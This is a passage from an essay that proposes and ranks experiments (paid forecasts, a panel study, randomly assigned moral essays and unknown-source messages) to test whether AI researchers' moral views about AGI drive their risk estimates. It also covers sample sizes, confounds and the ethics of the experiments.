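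The main weakness is that payment can show whether researchers believe their estimates, but not why. If moral views and risk estimates still match when researchers are paid for accuracy, moral views could have shaped sincere beliefs, or sincere beliefs could have shaped moral views. The forecasts also cover only one year, and someone could get them all right and still be wrong about extinction. Some AI researchers would also have inside knowledge of the answers or could influence them, so the organisers should leave out questions about a participant's own employer.

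### Following researchers for years

A panel study would measure the same researchers' moral views and risk estimates every six months to see which changes first. It could not assign people to jobs at random, so it would have to compare those who change jobs with those who stay. If moral views drive risk estimates, researchers who disapprove of AGI more than their risk estimates would predict should tend to raise those estimates later. If risk estimates drive moral views, these researchers should keep their estimates and come to disapprove less.

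Job changes would help separate selection from interest and self-justification, but there may be too few of them. Suppose 1,000 researchers take part, 15% change jobs each year, and a tenth of those moves are between building AI and working on its dangers. That gives 15 useful moves a year, so collecting 100 would take more than six years. People who leave AI altogether may also stop answering, and they could be the ones whose views have changed most.

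Even if one belief clearly changed before the other, that wouldn't prove that the first change caused the second. If Ruth makes new friends who think AGI is both wrong and dangerous, she might adopt their moral view in the spring and their risk estimate in the autumn. A surprising event could be more informative. If a serious accident raised everyone's risk estimates at once, researchers could use the panel to check whether inherent evaluations changed afterwards.

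### Why AI researchers are difficult subjects

AI researchers may guess the purpose of these experiments, since many of them run experiments for a living and the questions about AGI's risks would follow an essay on its ethics. To check whether this matters, the organisers could tell a random quarter of the participants what result they expect. If this group answers like everyone else, guessing probably isn't producing the result.

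Seeing through Thaler's design has the opposite effect. Someone who knows Bayes' rule may work out that the messages are uninformative and answer 50% every time, whatever they want to believe. A finding of no bias might then show only that AI researchers are good at probability. The organisers could ask afterwards which participants had worked this out, and check whether the others show a gap.

There also aren't many AI researchers, and they know one another. If someone posts an essay meant for another group online in the first week, the control group may read it too. So the organisers should test the materials on computer science students first, then run all the groups within a few days.

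Persuading AI researchers raises an ethical problem. Some of them decide how carefully to test powerful systems, and an essay that made AGI seem admirable could make them less careful, which is the effect the experiment is designed to detect. Everyone should eventually see both essays and learn that the essays were assigned at random. But the organisers would also want to measure the estimates again after a month to see whether the effect lasts, so the explanation would have to wait until then. A compromise is to leave out anyone who is about to make an important safety decision.

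Barron and colleagues avoided this problem by only reminding people of values they already held. They describe this reminder as fairly weak, so an experiment that used it would probably need a larger sample. Thaler's design uses false messages but isn't deceptive, because participants know that one source lies and see all the correct answers at the end. The panel's main risk is to privacy. A researcher's employer, seniority and country may be enough to identify her, and her company might be unhappy to learn that she thinks its main project is wrong.

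### Which experiment should come first?

Here is one way to rank the designs by what they would settle for their cost, using the rough sample sizes worked out above:

| | People | Time | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Moral essays** | 700 | A few months | Whether changing researchers' moral views changes their risk estimates |
| **2. Unknown source** | 100 to 300 | A few weeks | Whether researchers trust information more when it suits their moral views |
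| **3. Panel** | 1,000 | Six years or more | Which belief usually changes first |
| **4. Paid forecasts** | 2,400 | Over a year | Whether researchers believe the estimates they give |

The essay experiment ranks first because it is the only one of the four that randomly assigns moral arguments to participants. The unknown-source experiment costs less and would suit a team that can reach only a hundred researchers, but on its own it can't separate the influence of moral views from that of reputation or friendship. Paid forecasts rank last because they are expensive and can't show which belief came first.

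Two of the cheaper designs work better together. After the essays, participants could spend ten minutes rating messages from an unknown source. If readers of the "wrong" essay then trusted reports of danger more than readers of the "right" essay did, the difference couldn't come from their careers or friends, because random assignment would have made those similar in both groups. The organisers could also pay everyone for accuracy on a few one-year forecasts, so that giving an answer just to please them would cost participants money.

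The panel study should probably wait for the results of the essay experiment. If the essays change researchers' estimates, the panel could show whether the same thing happens over a career. If the essays change their moral views but not their estimates, a slower influence would still be possible, but a six-year search for it would be harder to justify.
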